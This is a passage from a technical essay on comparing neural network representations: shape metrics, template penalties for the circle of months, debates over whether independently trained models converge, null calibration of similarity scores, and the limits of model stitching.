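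*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) shows when this construction gives a proper distance. If G is a group of linear maps that preserve distances, the minimum of ‖X − g(T)‖ over G is zero exactly when the tables are equivalent, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality. For example, if the donor is 0.2 from the template and a second model is 0.3 from it, the two models are at most 0.5 apart. Common scores do not guarantee this. The paper reports that a dissimilarity based on the average CCA correlation broke the triangle inequality for about 10 per cent of 100,000 sampled pairs of image networks.

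Their strictest example allows only reordering the coordinates. The next allows all rotations, which gives the Procrustes distance. Uniform scaling changes distances, so they measure the angle between normalised tables.

A training penalty needs the same precaution. If the template's radius can adjust freely, the remaining penalty is ‖X‖²·(1 − S²), where S is the Procrustes similarity. The network can bring this close to zero by shrinking all twelve months towards one point, without making them any more circular. Dividing by ‖X‖² or fixing the radius prevents this.

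### Three ways to penalise a wrong shape

The most direct method is to fit the best rotation of the template to the activations and penalise the remaining difference. For the months, the template T has 12 rows and 2 columns, and the activations X have 12 rows and 4,096 columns, both centred. The 2 × 4,096 matrix TᵀX has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold matching directions in the two spaces and Σ holds the strength of each match. Dropping Σ leaves P = UVᵀ, which places the template's plane in the activation space without stretching it. The penalty is ‖X − TP‖².

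Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, use this decomposition to map one language model's vectors onto another's. Each vector describes the change at a layer that most promotes a given word. They fit the map on 6,000 words and test it on 300 others. One could likewise fit P on nine months and check its predictions for the other three. Without such a check, the fit overstates how well the model matches the template. Twelve mutually perpendicular vectors of equal length have a Procrustes similarity of 0.43 to the circle, even though they contain no calendar order.

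The designer can also compare the pairwise relations directly, which requires no fitting. The designer writes down the template's 66 distances, or its table of inner products TTᵀ, and penalises ‖XXᵀ − TTᵀ‖². For centred tables, this penalty is zero exactly when X is a rotated copy of T. The template is now a 12 × 12 table that applies to a model of any width.

The two penalties are zero for the same arrangements but weight errors differently. If a model's months match the unit circle except that their radii alternate between 0.1 too large and 0.1 too small, the Procrustes penalty is 0.12 and the inner-product penalty is 1.45. If the radii are right but the months alternate between 0.1 above and 0.1 below the plane, the Procrustes penalty is still 0.12, but the inner-product penalty is only 0.014, because it depends on the fourth power of a small displacement out of the plane. This tolerance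 may be an advantage for the months, since Karkada and colleagues predict ripples outside the plane of the circle. The Procrustes penalty is better if the designer wants a flat circle.

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, describe each input by its similarity to a fixed list of other inputs, called anchors. With e(x) for the activation of input x and anchors a₁ to a\_k, the relative representation is

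r(x) = (cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(a\_k)))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two activations. With January and April as anchors, the circular template gives February the values (0.87, 0.50) and December (0.87, −0.50). January alone would not be enough, because February and December would both get 0.87. A penalty can compare these values with the ones a network produces, whatever its width or orientation. Moschella and colleagues note that such a comparison is differentiable, so one network could use it to teach another.

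Cosines are unaffected by rotation, reflection and the length of each activation, but they depend on where the origin is. If the circle's centre lies ten radii from the origin, perpendicular to the circle's plane, the cosine is 0.999 between January and February and 0.980 between January and July, so adjacent months are barely distinguishable from opposite ones. Moschella and colleagues rely on networks to centre their own representations, but RMSNorm does not centre them, so a designer would have to subtract the months' average before computing cosines.

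Their method assumes that retraining a model preserves the angles between its representations. They tested it on two sets of word embeddings, FastText and Word2Vec, with about 20,000 shared words and 300 random anchors. The average cosine between a word's two vectors was 0.01 in the original coordinates and 0.86 in the relative ones. But when they compared each word's ten nearest neighbours across the two sets, the overlap (shared neighbours divided by all neighbours in either list) was only 0.34 to 0.39. The broad arrangement of the words carried over much better than the fine detail, which a template for twelve closely related words depends on.

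Other similarity functions are unaffected by other changes. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) replaces the cosine with an inner product computed after whitening, which rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction. Whitening would turn an ellipse of months into a circle, so a template stated this way could not distinguish an ellipse from a circle.

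### Letting a prescribed shape shift, rotate and scale

All three penalties know which activation belongs to which month. Ye and Wei (2026), in *A Flow Matching Framework for Neural Representational Dissimilarity*, start instead from a cloud of points around a prescribed shape, such as a circle with a little noise. Flow matching is a technique from generative modelling that learns a velocity for each point in space, so that a simple starting cloud drifts until it resembles the data. Ye and Wei restrict the velocity to

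dx/dt = a + Ω(x − o) + λ(x − o), with Ωᵀ = −Ω

The vector a shifts the cloud, the matrix Ω rotates it around the point o, and the number λ scales it equally in all directions. All of them may vary over time. Because Ωᵀ = −Ω, the rotation term cannot change any length. Ye and Wei prove that the whole flow is equivalent to one rotation, one uniform scaling and one shift. They use this flow to fit the template to two sets of data, adjust the thickness of the noise, and define the distance between the sets as the divergence between the two fitted clouds. In a demonstration with two noisy squares at different angles, the restricted flow preserved the squares' shape, while an unrestricted flow distorted it. Ye and Wei have not yet applied the framework to deep networks.

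This measure ignores the order of the months, which is essential. The cloud has no labels, so twelve months arranged alphabetically around a circle fit it as well as twelve in calendar order. The distance also compares two fitted copies of the template rather than the template with the data, so it could be small even if the months fit the template poorly in both models. The likelihood of the activations under the fitted cloud would measure the fit itself.

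The restricted flow excludes reflections, but this guarantees that the months run in the right direction only if the data have no more dimensions than the template. In three or more dimensions, a rotation can turn the template's plane over, which makes the months run backwards. A user has to locate at least two months, such as January and April, to know the direction.

### Fitting the rotation once or at every step

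A designer using the Procrustes penalty must decide when to compute P. Todd and colleagues compute it once, before training, so the target stays fixed and the user knows in advance which plane to read. But the penalty then counts any later rotation of the months as an error, even though rotation leaves their shape intact. On a unit circle, a 30° turn within the plane adds 0.27 per month to the penalty, while stretching one axis by half, which distorts the shape, adds only 0.125.

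Refitting P at every step removes this resistance. It's also simple to implement. Because P is already at its best value, small changes in it don't affect the penalty to first order, so the gradient with respect to X is 2(X − TP), with P treated as a constant. But the plane can move throughout training, so the user has to look it up at the end and again after any further training. Small batches also make the fit less informative. With only two months in a batch, a rotation can always match their direction exactly, so the penalty depends only on the distance between them.

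The choice matters less for a network trained from scratch with a single template. Any network that contains the circle can be rotated to put the circle in the required plane without changing the function it computes, so fixing an arbitrary plane rules out no function, although Adam may find some planes easier than others. A second template adds a constraint, because the rotation that moves the months into place also moves the weekdays. Fixing both planes therefore fixes the angle between them. The same holds for templates at two different layers, because the same rotation must apply to the whole residual stream. Unless there is evidence that models share these angles, it is safer to refit each family separately.

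### When too many maps are allowed

A larger group of transformations makes agreement easier to find, because more arrangements count as the same shape. The metric from Williams and colleagues has a parameter α that moves gradually between two groups. At α = 1 it ignores rotations, and at α = 0 it first whitens both tables and so ignores every invertible linear map. The ellipse from the earlier example, three times as long as it is wide, is 27° from the circle at α = 1 and 0° from it at α = 0. Williams and colleagues also found that metrics that allow more transformations need more inputs to give a stable value, because a flexible alignment can fit chance patterns in the sample.

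One can measure a template's strength by counting the independent numbers it fixes. The table lists these counts for twelve months in general position, first when they lie in a known plane and then in the full activation space.

| Maps the template permits | Numbers fixed in a known plane | Numbers fixed in 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| none | 24 | 49,152 |
| rotation and shift | 21 | 66 |
| rotation, shift and uniform scaling | 20 | 65 |
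| any invertible linear map and shift | 18 | 0 |

A full table of coordinates contains 49,152 numbers, but 66 are enough to describe the shape, one for each pair of months. Allowing uniform scaling removes one of those 66, and allowing all invertible linear maps removes the rest.

The zero follows from a general fact about affine maps, which combine a linear map with a shift. Points are affinely independent if none of them lies in the flat space through the others, as with three points that are not on one line. An invertible affine map can carry any n affinely independent points onto any other n such points. For example, the template points might be (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a model might have the same inputs at (2, 1), (5, 1) and (4, 2). Shifting by (2, 1) matches the first pair. The linear part then has to send (1, 0) to (3, 0) and (0, 1) to (2, 1), which are the rows of its matrix.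 Because any triangle can be matched this way, testing the template takes a fourth point. If that point is at (1, 1) in the template, it must be at (7, 2) in the model.

In D dimensions, an affine map can generally fit the first D + 1 points exactly, so those points do not test the template. A template that permitted every affine map would therefore rule out almost nothing in a 4,096-dimensional model, whether it came from a donor's twelve measured months or even a thousand measured words. A rotation-based template can be tested from the second point onward, or from the third if it also permits uniform scaling, whatever the model's width.

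A perfectly flat circle is slightly different, because its twelve points are not affinely independent and an invertible map can only turn them into a flat ellipse. But the problem returns with a linear readout, which may discard dimensions. For example, a matrix whose m-th row is u(m) sends the m-th of the twelve perpendicular vectors, which had a Procrustes similarity of 0.43 to the circle, exactly to its place on the circle. Reordering the rows can put the months in alphabetical order around an equally perfect circle. A linear projection that places a model's months in a circle is therefore no evidence that the model arranges them that way, unless the projection also correctly places months that were not used to fit it.

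## Do independently trained models agree on their overall geometry?

The largest comparisons of separately trained networks pair language models with vision models and use general collections of images and captions. They bear on the first premise of the argument for templates, that models share a representational geometry. A template can move between two existing models if they agree closely enough, and it is likely to suit their successors if agreement grows with capability. Most of the dispute since 2024 has been about whether agreement grows in this way. Models can still agree to some extent without that trend.

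### The case made in 2024

Huh and colleagues compared language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) with vision transformers of several sizes. Some vision models were trained on labelled images, some on images alone (MAE and DINOv2), and some on matching images with captions (CLIP). The test inputs were 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. The vision models received the images and the language models received the captions, so row i of each model's activation table corresponded to the same image-caption pair.

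For each layer of a language model, Huh and colleagues averaged the activations over the caption's tokens. For the vision models, they used a special token that collects information about the whole image. They clipped extreme values, scaled every activation to length one, and computed the mutual nearest-neighbour score with k = 10 for every pair of layers. They used the highest score as the result for each pair of models.

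Language models that predicted web text better also scored higher against the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. But the scores were low. The highest was about 0.16, meaning an image and its caption shared an average of 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. Two unrelated models would share about 0.1 neighbours, since each picks ten from 1,023 candidates. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with large differences still to explain.

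Huh and colleagues also compared 78 vision models with one another on 1,000 photographs of places. The models that did well on many of 19 classification tasks resembled each other more than the weak models did. They give several reasons to expect this: fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find a good representation if one exists, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions.

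They averaged over the caption's tokens, and saw no strong agreement when they used only the last token. This matters for a template for the months, which constrains the activation at one token. They also tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They preferred to compare neighbours because the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. Exact similarity does matter for a circle of months, because the distance between January and July is part of the shape.

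Their theoretical argument predicts much more than shared neighbours. It concerns contrastive learners, which are networks trained to tell things that occur together from things paired at random. Under idealised conditions, the inner product of two representations then approaches

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log( P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b)) ) + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If each of two events has probability 0.1 and they occur together with probability 0.03, the logarithm is log 3, or 1.1. Suppose now that images and sentences are both one-to-one records of the same events. The probabilities are then the same for both, and so are the tables of inner products, up to a constant that centring removes. The two shapes would then match up to a rotation, which is all that a template with a free orientation requires.

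The evidence tests a much weaker prediction. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the argument strictly holds only when an image and its caption carry the same information, and that a caption leaves out much of what the image contains. In a preliminary test, longer and more detailed captions raised the agreement between models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that researchers still have no consensus on which common representation the models are supposed to approach.

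### Why wide and deep models score higher by chance

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić show that part of the apparent trend can arise without any growth in agreement. More capable models usually have longer activation vectors and more layers, and both raise similarity scores even between unrelated representations.

Width affects CKA because chance correlations add up. Take two independent tables of random numbers with n inputs, d\_X and d\_Y coordinates, and variance 1 in every coordinate. The covariance between any one coordinate of X and any one of Y should be zero, but in a finite sample its square averages 1/(n − 1). There are d\_X·d\_Y such pairs, so the expected total is d\_X·d\_Y/(n − 1). CKA divides this by the two tables' own totals, which grow more slowly with width. For two tables of equal width d, the result is approximately

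chance CKA ≈ d / (n + d)

With 1,024 inputs, this gives a chance score of 0.43 for 768 coordinates and 0.80 for 4,096. For a vision model with 768 coordinates, the chance score with a language model rises from about 0.46 to 0.62 when the language model's width increases from 1,024 to 8,192. Real activations concentrate their variance in fewer directions than this calculation assumes, so their chance scores are lower, but they still rise with width.

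The problem is far worse for a small family of concepts. Two unrelated sets of twelve random vectors in 4,096 dimensions have a CKA of about 0.997, because random vectors in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular and almost equally far apart. A CKA of 0.99 between two models' averaged vectors for the twelve months might therefore not reflect any shared geometry.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score avoids this effect. Its chance value is k/(n − 1) at any width, because it depends only on the number of neighbours counted per model (k) and the number of candidates (n − 1). The chance value of Procrustes similarity rises with width. RSA is an exception among the measures that use all pairs, because its chance value stays near zero.

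Deeper models can get a higher similarity score by chance, because researchers usually report the best pair of layers and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while a 32-layer and a 40-layer model have 1,280. If the scores were independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest of 144 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 1,280 about 3.3. The real difference is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other.

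### Null calibration, step by step

Gröger and colleagues use null calibration, which estimates from the two models' own activations how high the score would be if the models were unrelated.

1. Compute the similarity for every pair of layers and keep the highest value. Call it T.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that each image is now paired with the caption of some other image. Use the same shuffle in all of that model's layers.
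3. Compute the similarity for every pair of layers again and keep the highest value.
4. Repeat the shuffling, for example 500 times. Together with T, this gives 501 values.
5. Sort them and take the value below which about 95 per cent of them fall, which here is the 476th. Call it τ.
6. Report (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if T is below τ.

Shuffling preserves the width, depth and distribution of the activations and destroys only the correspondence between inputs. Calibration keeps a perfect score at 1. If the best pair of layers has a CKA of 0.85 and τ is 0.80, the calibrated score is 0.05/0.20 = 0.25.

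The search for the best layers has to be repeated after every shuffle. When Gröger and colleagues simulated models with unrelated random layers, calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still gave deeper models higher scores.

The method assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. Suppose they are 100 sentences for each of the twelve months. Shuffling the 1,200 sentences individually would separate sentences about the same month. The original pairing would then score higher than the shuffled ones because both models group sentences by month, even if one arranged the months in a circle and the other in no order. For grouped data, Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles, which here means exchanging whole months.

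### What survives calibration

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 model pairs, each pairing one of 12 language models with one of 17 vision models, using the same 1,024 images and captions. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with the language model's capability, before and after calibration. They computed the Procrustes correlation on only 48 of the pairs because calibrating it takes a lot of computation.

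| Measure | Correlation with capability before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| CKA with a built-in correction for width | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The high correlation for uncalibrated CKA is compatible with the very weak trend that Huh and colleagues noticed, since a correlation can be high even when the slope is small. Capability accounts for 74 per cent of the variation in linear CKA before calibration and 20 per cent after. Width seems to be only part of the explanation. The version of CKA in the third row already subtracts the bias from width, but it still shows a clear trend until the calibration also corrects for the search over layers.

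These models do share some overall geometry, since a correlation of 0.45 is above zero and all 204 pairs score above chance on the global measures too. The calibrated scores give little sign that more capable models share more of it. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are near each other, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. They found no such agreement on how far apart those neighbours are. A version of CKA that compares distances only between close pairs showed no alignment after calibration.

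This weakens the case for a template that fixes distances, because every month can keep the same neighbours when the circle of months is stretched.

### Which inputs are related, and how far apart they are

Unlike CKA, the neighbour score considers only nearby inputs and ignores the size of the distances between them. You et al. argue that Gröger et al. therefore could not tell which of these two differences preserved the trend. Separating them required a measure that covers the whole set of inputs but still ignores the size of distances.

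They use the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the points. One builds it by going through the pairs from the closest to the farthest and linking a pair only if no chain of earlier links already connects it. A tree over n points always has n − 1 links. The spanning-tree overlap is the share of links that two models have in common:

overlap = (number of links in both trees) / (n − 1)

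Suppose a model's months lie on a slightly uneven circle whose widest gap is between December and January. The tree links each month to the next, from January to December, but doesn't link December to January. If another model's widest gap is between June and July, its tree omits the June–July link instead, so the two trees share 10 of their 11 links, an overlap of 0.91.

Across the same 204 pairs of models, the neighbour score and the spanning-tree overlap both stayed above chance after calibration, and both generally rose with capability. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968. You et al. conclude that models converge on global as well as local relations.

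However, You et al. note that their tree captures only one kind of global structure. It shows how the points are connected but contains no information about loops, which a circular template needs. For example, twelve months on a straight line from January to December have the same tree as twelve months on a circle whose widest gap is between December and January. The overlap would be 1, although only the circle closes.

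They then add distances without changing the links. They first divide all distances in a model by a typical large distance, so that overall scale does not matter. A neighbour or link that both models share no longer counts as 1 but as

w = exp( −|log D\_X − log D\_Y| / τ )

where D\_X and D\_Y are the two models' distances for that pair. The number τ here is a tolerance and has nothing to do with the threshold in null calibration. With τ = 1, a pair whose distances differ by 10 per cent still counts as 0.91. With τ = 0.01 it counts for almost nothing. The table gives the average calibrated score at each tolerance, as a share of the score that ignores distances.

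| Tolerance τ | Weight of a pair that differs by 10% | Neighbour score kept | Spanning-tree overlap kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | below 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter tolerance must lower the score of any two models that are not identical in shape, so these falls alone are not evidence against convergence. The evidence against it is that the advantage of more capable models shrank as the tolerance tightened, for both neighbours and the tree. You et al. tested this with rank correlations inside each model family, which would stay the same if every score shrank by the same factor. The correlations weakened significantly for both language and vision models. Some of that weakening could come from noise, since very small scores are harder to rank.

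The first two rows of the table are roughly what we would expect if the distances for shared pairs typically differed by 10 to 20 per cent. A designer might accept errors of that size, since all twelve months remained readable when one axis of the circle was stretched by half. However, this estimate covers only the pairs that both models link, and most of a caption's nearest neighbours are not among its image's neighbours. The strictest tolerance that You and colleagues tried, 0.0001, requires distances to agree to about a hundredth of a per cent, which is more precise than any template needs. At that tolerance, 89.7 per cent of model pairs still beat chance on neighbours and 40.2 per cent on the tree.

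You et al. found the same flattening when they repeated the test with distances adjusted to the local spread of the data, instead of straight-line distances, and with 143 pairs of video and language models.

### What happens with millions of inputs

All these results use about a thousand inputs, so the nearest neighbours are rather distant. If a collection has only one photograph of a sports car, its nearest neighbours in a vision model may be a lorry and a racetrack, and its caption could easily have the same neighbours in a language model because nothing closer is available. With a million photographs, the nearest neighbours can be cars in the same pose in the vision model and captions about the same make of car in the language model, so the two sets no longer match even though both are reasonable.

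*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping the 1,024 Wikipedia images as queries and enlarging the collection from which the models pick neighbours. With DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 in the original collection to 0.008 among 15 million images and captions, and the score for the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. The largest collection comes from a different dataset, LAION, so more than size changed, but the score also dropped steeply within the Wikipedia data as the collection grew to a million.

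Any two models are less likely to agree when there are so many candidates, so the comparison needs a control. Koepke and colleagues ran the same test on pairs of models of the same kind. OpenLLaMA-3B and OpenLLaMA-13B agreed on the nearest neighbour for 59 to 62 per cent of captions at every candidate-set size up to a million. Two DINOv2 models agreed on 35 to 45 per cent. No pair of the same kind lost more than half its score, while the score between image and text fell about fiftyfold over the same range.

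The drop persisted after choosing the best layers again at each size, and with other vision and language models. Replacing the short Wikipedia captions with detailed descriptions of about 500 words raised the scores but did not prevent the drop.

Among a million candidates, stronger language models also no longer agreed noticeably better with DINOv2 on an input's ten nearest neighbours. Koepke and colleagues then tested 55 language models, including recent ones, on the original 1,024 inputs. When capability is measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the recent models depart from the older models' trend, and their agreement with DINOv2 levels off. When it is measured by something closer to plain text prediction, the old trend partly continues. They kept the vision models fixed, so a better vision model might still change where agreement levels off.

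### The dispute over what counts as local

Koepke and colleagues interpret the survival of the neighbour score differently from Gröger and colleagues. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about one per cent of the data. When Koepke and colleagues kept the number of neighbours at one per cent of the collection as it grew, the score remained stable and the trend with capability returned. On their reading, the measure that Gröger and colleagues call local detects only broad categories, such as whether two pictures both show vehicles. Agreement on the few closest items among a million, which is local in a stricter sense, collapses.

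The results of Gröger and colleagues partly fit this reading. Their trend is nearly as strong with 100 neighbours, a tenth of all inputs, as with ten, so it does not depend on small neighbourhoods. But coarseness alone does not explain why CKA loses its trend, because CKA is also coarse, depending mostly on the few directions of largest variance. The distinction that You and colleagues draw explains this better. Models may increasingly agree on which broad groups belong together without increasingly agreeing on the distances between those groups.

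Koepke and colleagues narrowed down what vision and language models share, using photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into a thousand categories, and long descriptions of each photograph. They reduced both models' activations to a few principal components and measured RSA with rank correlations. Agreement was highest, at 0.75, with only the top three components, and fell to 0.55 when the rest were added. Two models of the same kind agree on the remaining components, so these are not noise but finer detail that vision and language models organise differently.

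The arrangement of the months is part of that finer detail. In a large collection of text, broad agreement would mean that both models group the month names together and separate them from animal names. The models could still differ on whether February lies between January and March, and even more easily on whether the twelve months form a circle. If only coarse structure transferred, a designer could reuse a template for how categories are arranged, but not for how the members of a category are arranged.

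### Do directions agree where positions do not?

A reply to the critics came in September 2026. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, compare the directions between inputs. Two maps of a city may place the station at different coordinates and still agree on which way to walk from the station to the museum. With a and b for the two models' activations after alignment, their score for inputs i and j is

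cos(a\_i − a\_j, b\_i − b\_j)

They tested 25 vision models and 19 language models. For each model, they kept 500 principal components and whitened them so that every direction had equal variance. They then fitted one rotation per pair of models on 10,000 captioned images and computed the scores on another 10,000.

Directions had an average cosine of 0.31 between vision and language models and 0.73 among language models. For positions, measured as cos(a\_i, b\_i), the averages were 0.19 and 0.36. Networks with random weights scored close to zero on directions, so the architecture alone does not produce the agreement.

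Averaging many images or texts of the same concept raised the scores. The direction from cat to dog, for instance, then runs from the average of all cats to the average of all dogs. With this averaging, the directional score was a cosine of 0.49 (an angle of about 61°) between vision and language models and 0.91 (about 24°) among language models.

Shang and colleagues find better agreement on directions than on positions largely because of how they compare positions. After fitting the rotation, they add each model's average activation back. The averages of two models can point anywhere, which lowers the positional score, but subtracting one activation from another in the same model cancels them out. Without the averages, the two scores should have been about equal, because if centred and whitened activations of the same input have an average cosine of ρ, the differences between two unrelated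 inputs also have an average cosine of about ρ. The study therefore mainly shows that models agree better when the comparison allows a shift. Procrustes and CKA already allow one, and a template can too.

The alignment is also more flexible than a rotation, because whitening beforehand would stretch months arranged in an ellipse into a circle. High agreement after whitening therefore supports a template that permits such stretching, but does not show that the original distances match.

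The study by Shang and colleagues also does not directly contradict Koepke and colleagues. It did not measure nearest neighbours or CKA, and most random pairs of inputs are far apart, so the directions between them depend largely on coarse differences. The scores also rose when Shang and colleagues kept fewer principal components (from 0.73 with 500 components to 0.84 with 20 for language models), as one would expect if the models agree best on their main components.

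They also fine-tuned a CLIP vision model to classify ImageNet photographs and compared it with the original. Over ten passes through the data, the directional score in the deep layers fell from 1.0 to 0.72, while the positional score changed by less than 0.05. Fine-tuning had rearranged the activations for different inputs relative to one another but left the activations as a whole in roughly the same place. A template taken from a model may therefore not fit a fine-tuned version of that model.

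### Agreement depends on the inputs

Every activation depends on both the network and the input, so a similarity score does too. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* makes this point in arguing against explanations of agreement that consider only the models and their capacity. The collapse in the larger collections is one example, since the networks did not change.

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, December 2025) compared nearly sixty models of molecules, materials and proteins. On inputs similar to the training data, the strong models had closely matching representations, while the weak models' representations differed from one another. On structures very different from the training data, nearly all the models collapsed onto representations that carried little information.

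Models can look alike because they fail to make the same distinctions. If two language models had barely seen the names of the months in some rare language, all twelve activations might lie close together in both. High similarity over a wider set of words would then not show that the models share a usable geometry for the calendar. A designer should check that each model can tell the months apart before comparing shapes.

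### How much this says about two language models

A template would normally be taken from one language model and applied to another, and both models receive the same sentences. A vision model and a language model receive different information, even when the text is a caption for the image. For example, a photograph may show a car's colour, which the caption may omit, but it cannot show who owns the car. Disagreement between vision and language models can therefore come from the inputs, so low scores between them do not imply low scores between two language models given the same text.

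Comparisons between language models support this. The two OpenLLaMA models still shared nearest neighbours when the collection grew, although they belong to one family and share a training recipe. On long captions for the original 1,024 images, Koepke and colleagues also found RSA values of 0.92 to 0.99 between language models, against 0.48 to 0.64 between language models and DINOv2. So the loss of fine-grained agreement between image and text models is weak evidence against a template shared by language models.

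The stronger agreement is weaker evidence for the platonic representation hypothesis. Shang and colleagues point out that modern language models learn from overlapping collections of web pages, books and code, so their agreement could reflect the text they share rather than the world it describes. The cause of the agreement matters to a designer only if the template is meant for a model trained on something else, such as a different language or synthetic data.

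Other findings apply to language models with little change. CKA rises with width whatever the inputs, and searching for the best-matching pair of layers favours deep models in any comparison.

The high scores also come from comparing representations of whole captions, usually averaged over their tokens, at whichever layers match best, but a template for the months constrains one token at a chosen layer. To test whether two language models agree there, one would give both the same sentences, average each model's activations at that token for each month, and compare the distances among the twelve averages. Repeatedly shuffling the month labels in one model, and redoing any search over layers after each shuffle, would give the score to expect by chance.

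## What does it show when one model can use another's activations?

Similarity scores compare two models' activations but don't measure how each model uses them. Model stitching tests this by feeding one model's activations into the later layers of another. If the second model still performs well, its later layers can use what the first has computed. However, a small trained map has to connect the two models, and the more flexible it is, the weaker the evidence that they share geometry.

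### How to stitch two networks together

Call the model that supplies the activations A, or the sender, and the model that takes them in B, or the receiver.

1. Choose layer i of A and layer j of B, and freeze the weights of both models.
2. Run an input through A as far as layer i, which gives the activation h\_A.
3. Apply an affine map, M·h\_A + b, where M is a matrix and b is a shift. In a transformer, the same map applies to every token.
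4. Feed the result into B's layers after layer j and take B's output.
5. Train only M and b.
6. On new inputs, compare the stitched model with B on its own. The loss in performance is the stitching penalty.

Stitching needs a map between the two networks, and the map has to be simple. Without a map, stitching would fail even for two networks that differ only by a rotation. If all of B's later layers were retrained instead, they might learn the task from almost any input. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) found that such retraining can fail to distinguish a trained sender from an untrained one. With a simple map, an untrained sender gives a high penalty, especially in later layers.

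Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015. They found that some early layers of a network trained to recognise places could replace those of AlexNet, an influential image classifier. Bansal and colleagues used stitching to ask whether good networks generally end up with similar representations. Two networks that differed only in their random starting point could be stitched at every layer, with at most 3 percentage points more errors on CIFAR-10. Networks that had learned their features from ImageNet without labels could be stitched into one trained with labels, with up to 5 points more errors. Stitching early layers trained on 25,000 images into a network trained on 10,000 improved the second network, which a symmetric score such as CKA could not have shown.

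Stitching and CKA sometimes gave very different results. CKA between a CIFAR-10 network trained without labels and one trained with them ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, but the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points. To show how this can happen, Bansal and colleagues describe adding 1,000 coordinates of random noise to a representation. The noise lowers its CKA with the original, but a stitch can discard the extra coordinates.

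### The map can change the shape

Suppose again that model A places the months on a circle and model B places them on an ellipse three times as long as it is wide. A stitch from A to B only needs to multiply the first coordinate by three. B then receives exactly the activations it normally works with, and the penalty is zero. But someone who reads B's months with A's circular template still gets eight of the twelve wrong.

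The stitching penalty leaves out any difference the map can remove, so with an affine map it doesn't measure stretching or shearing. Bansal and colleagues point out that researchers can choose the family of maps to suit the question, for instance by allowing only rotations. Most stitching studies allow any affine map, so their results provide little evidence about distances and angles.

### A map trained on the task can take a shortcut

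The usual way to train the map is to reward correct outputs from the stitched model. This training doesn't require the mapped activations to resemble those B normally computes.

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found a possible problem when they stitched 16 small image networks in every combination of layers. A sender's layer worked well in almost any earlier position in the receiver, even near the start, although they had expected it to fit only one or two layers at a similar depth. This may be because the stitch only needs to pass on the image's class, which late layers contain. Or the stitch may "hack" the receiver by giving it unnatural activations that happen to produce the right answer. To test for hacking, they trained a second set of maps to reproduce the receiver's own activations. The ordinary stitches usually produced activations further from the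 receiver's own than the second set did, but the difference was not large or consistent enough to show whether they were hacking the receiver.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024) provided stronger evidence in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They stitched ten copies each of a convolutional network (ResNet-18) and a small vision transformer, including stitches between layers of the same network. A layer should be more similar to itself than to any other layer, since a map that changes nothing gives a perfect match. With maps trained on the task, this was true for only 64 per cent of the layers in the convolutional networks and 24 per cent in the transformers. Many layers had similar scores, so small differences could decide the ranking.

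They also trained a detector for each layer to recognise activations unlike those the layer normally produces. In most cases, the detector completely separated the stitched activations from the receiver's own. This happened even for some layers stitched to themselves, although training had started from a map that changed nothing. The receiver could therefore classify images correctly from activations that did not resemble its own, so its accuracy was not evidence that the two models arranged the images alike.

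### Networks that rely on different cues

Two models can also share much less information than successful stitching suggests. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) gave each handwritten digit its own background colour, so a network could identify the digit from either its shape or the colour. They trained one network on images where only the shape was informative and others on images where only the colour was. On the images with matching colours, every colour network could be stitched into the shape network at every layer, and the stitched networks were more accurate than the shape network alone.

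A colour network might still have passed on information about shape that it did not use. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues took a receiver trained on grey digits, with an accuracy of 99.0 per cent, and trained the stitch on plain patches of colour with no digits. The stitched model named the digit assigned to each colour with 100 per cent accuracy. When they replaced the sender with random noise grouped into ten clusters, the receiver still sorted the clusters correctly.

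This is partly because an affine map can send ten affinely independent points to any ten places. In a layer where each image is a single vector, the stitch can therefore move each of ten cluster centres into the region that the receiver associates with a different digit, almost regardless of how the clusters were originally arranged.

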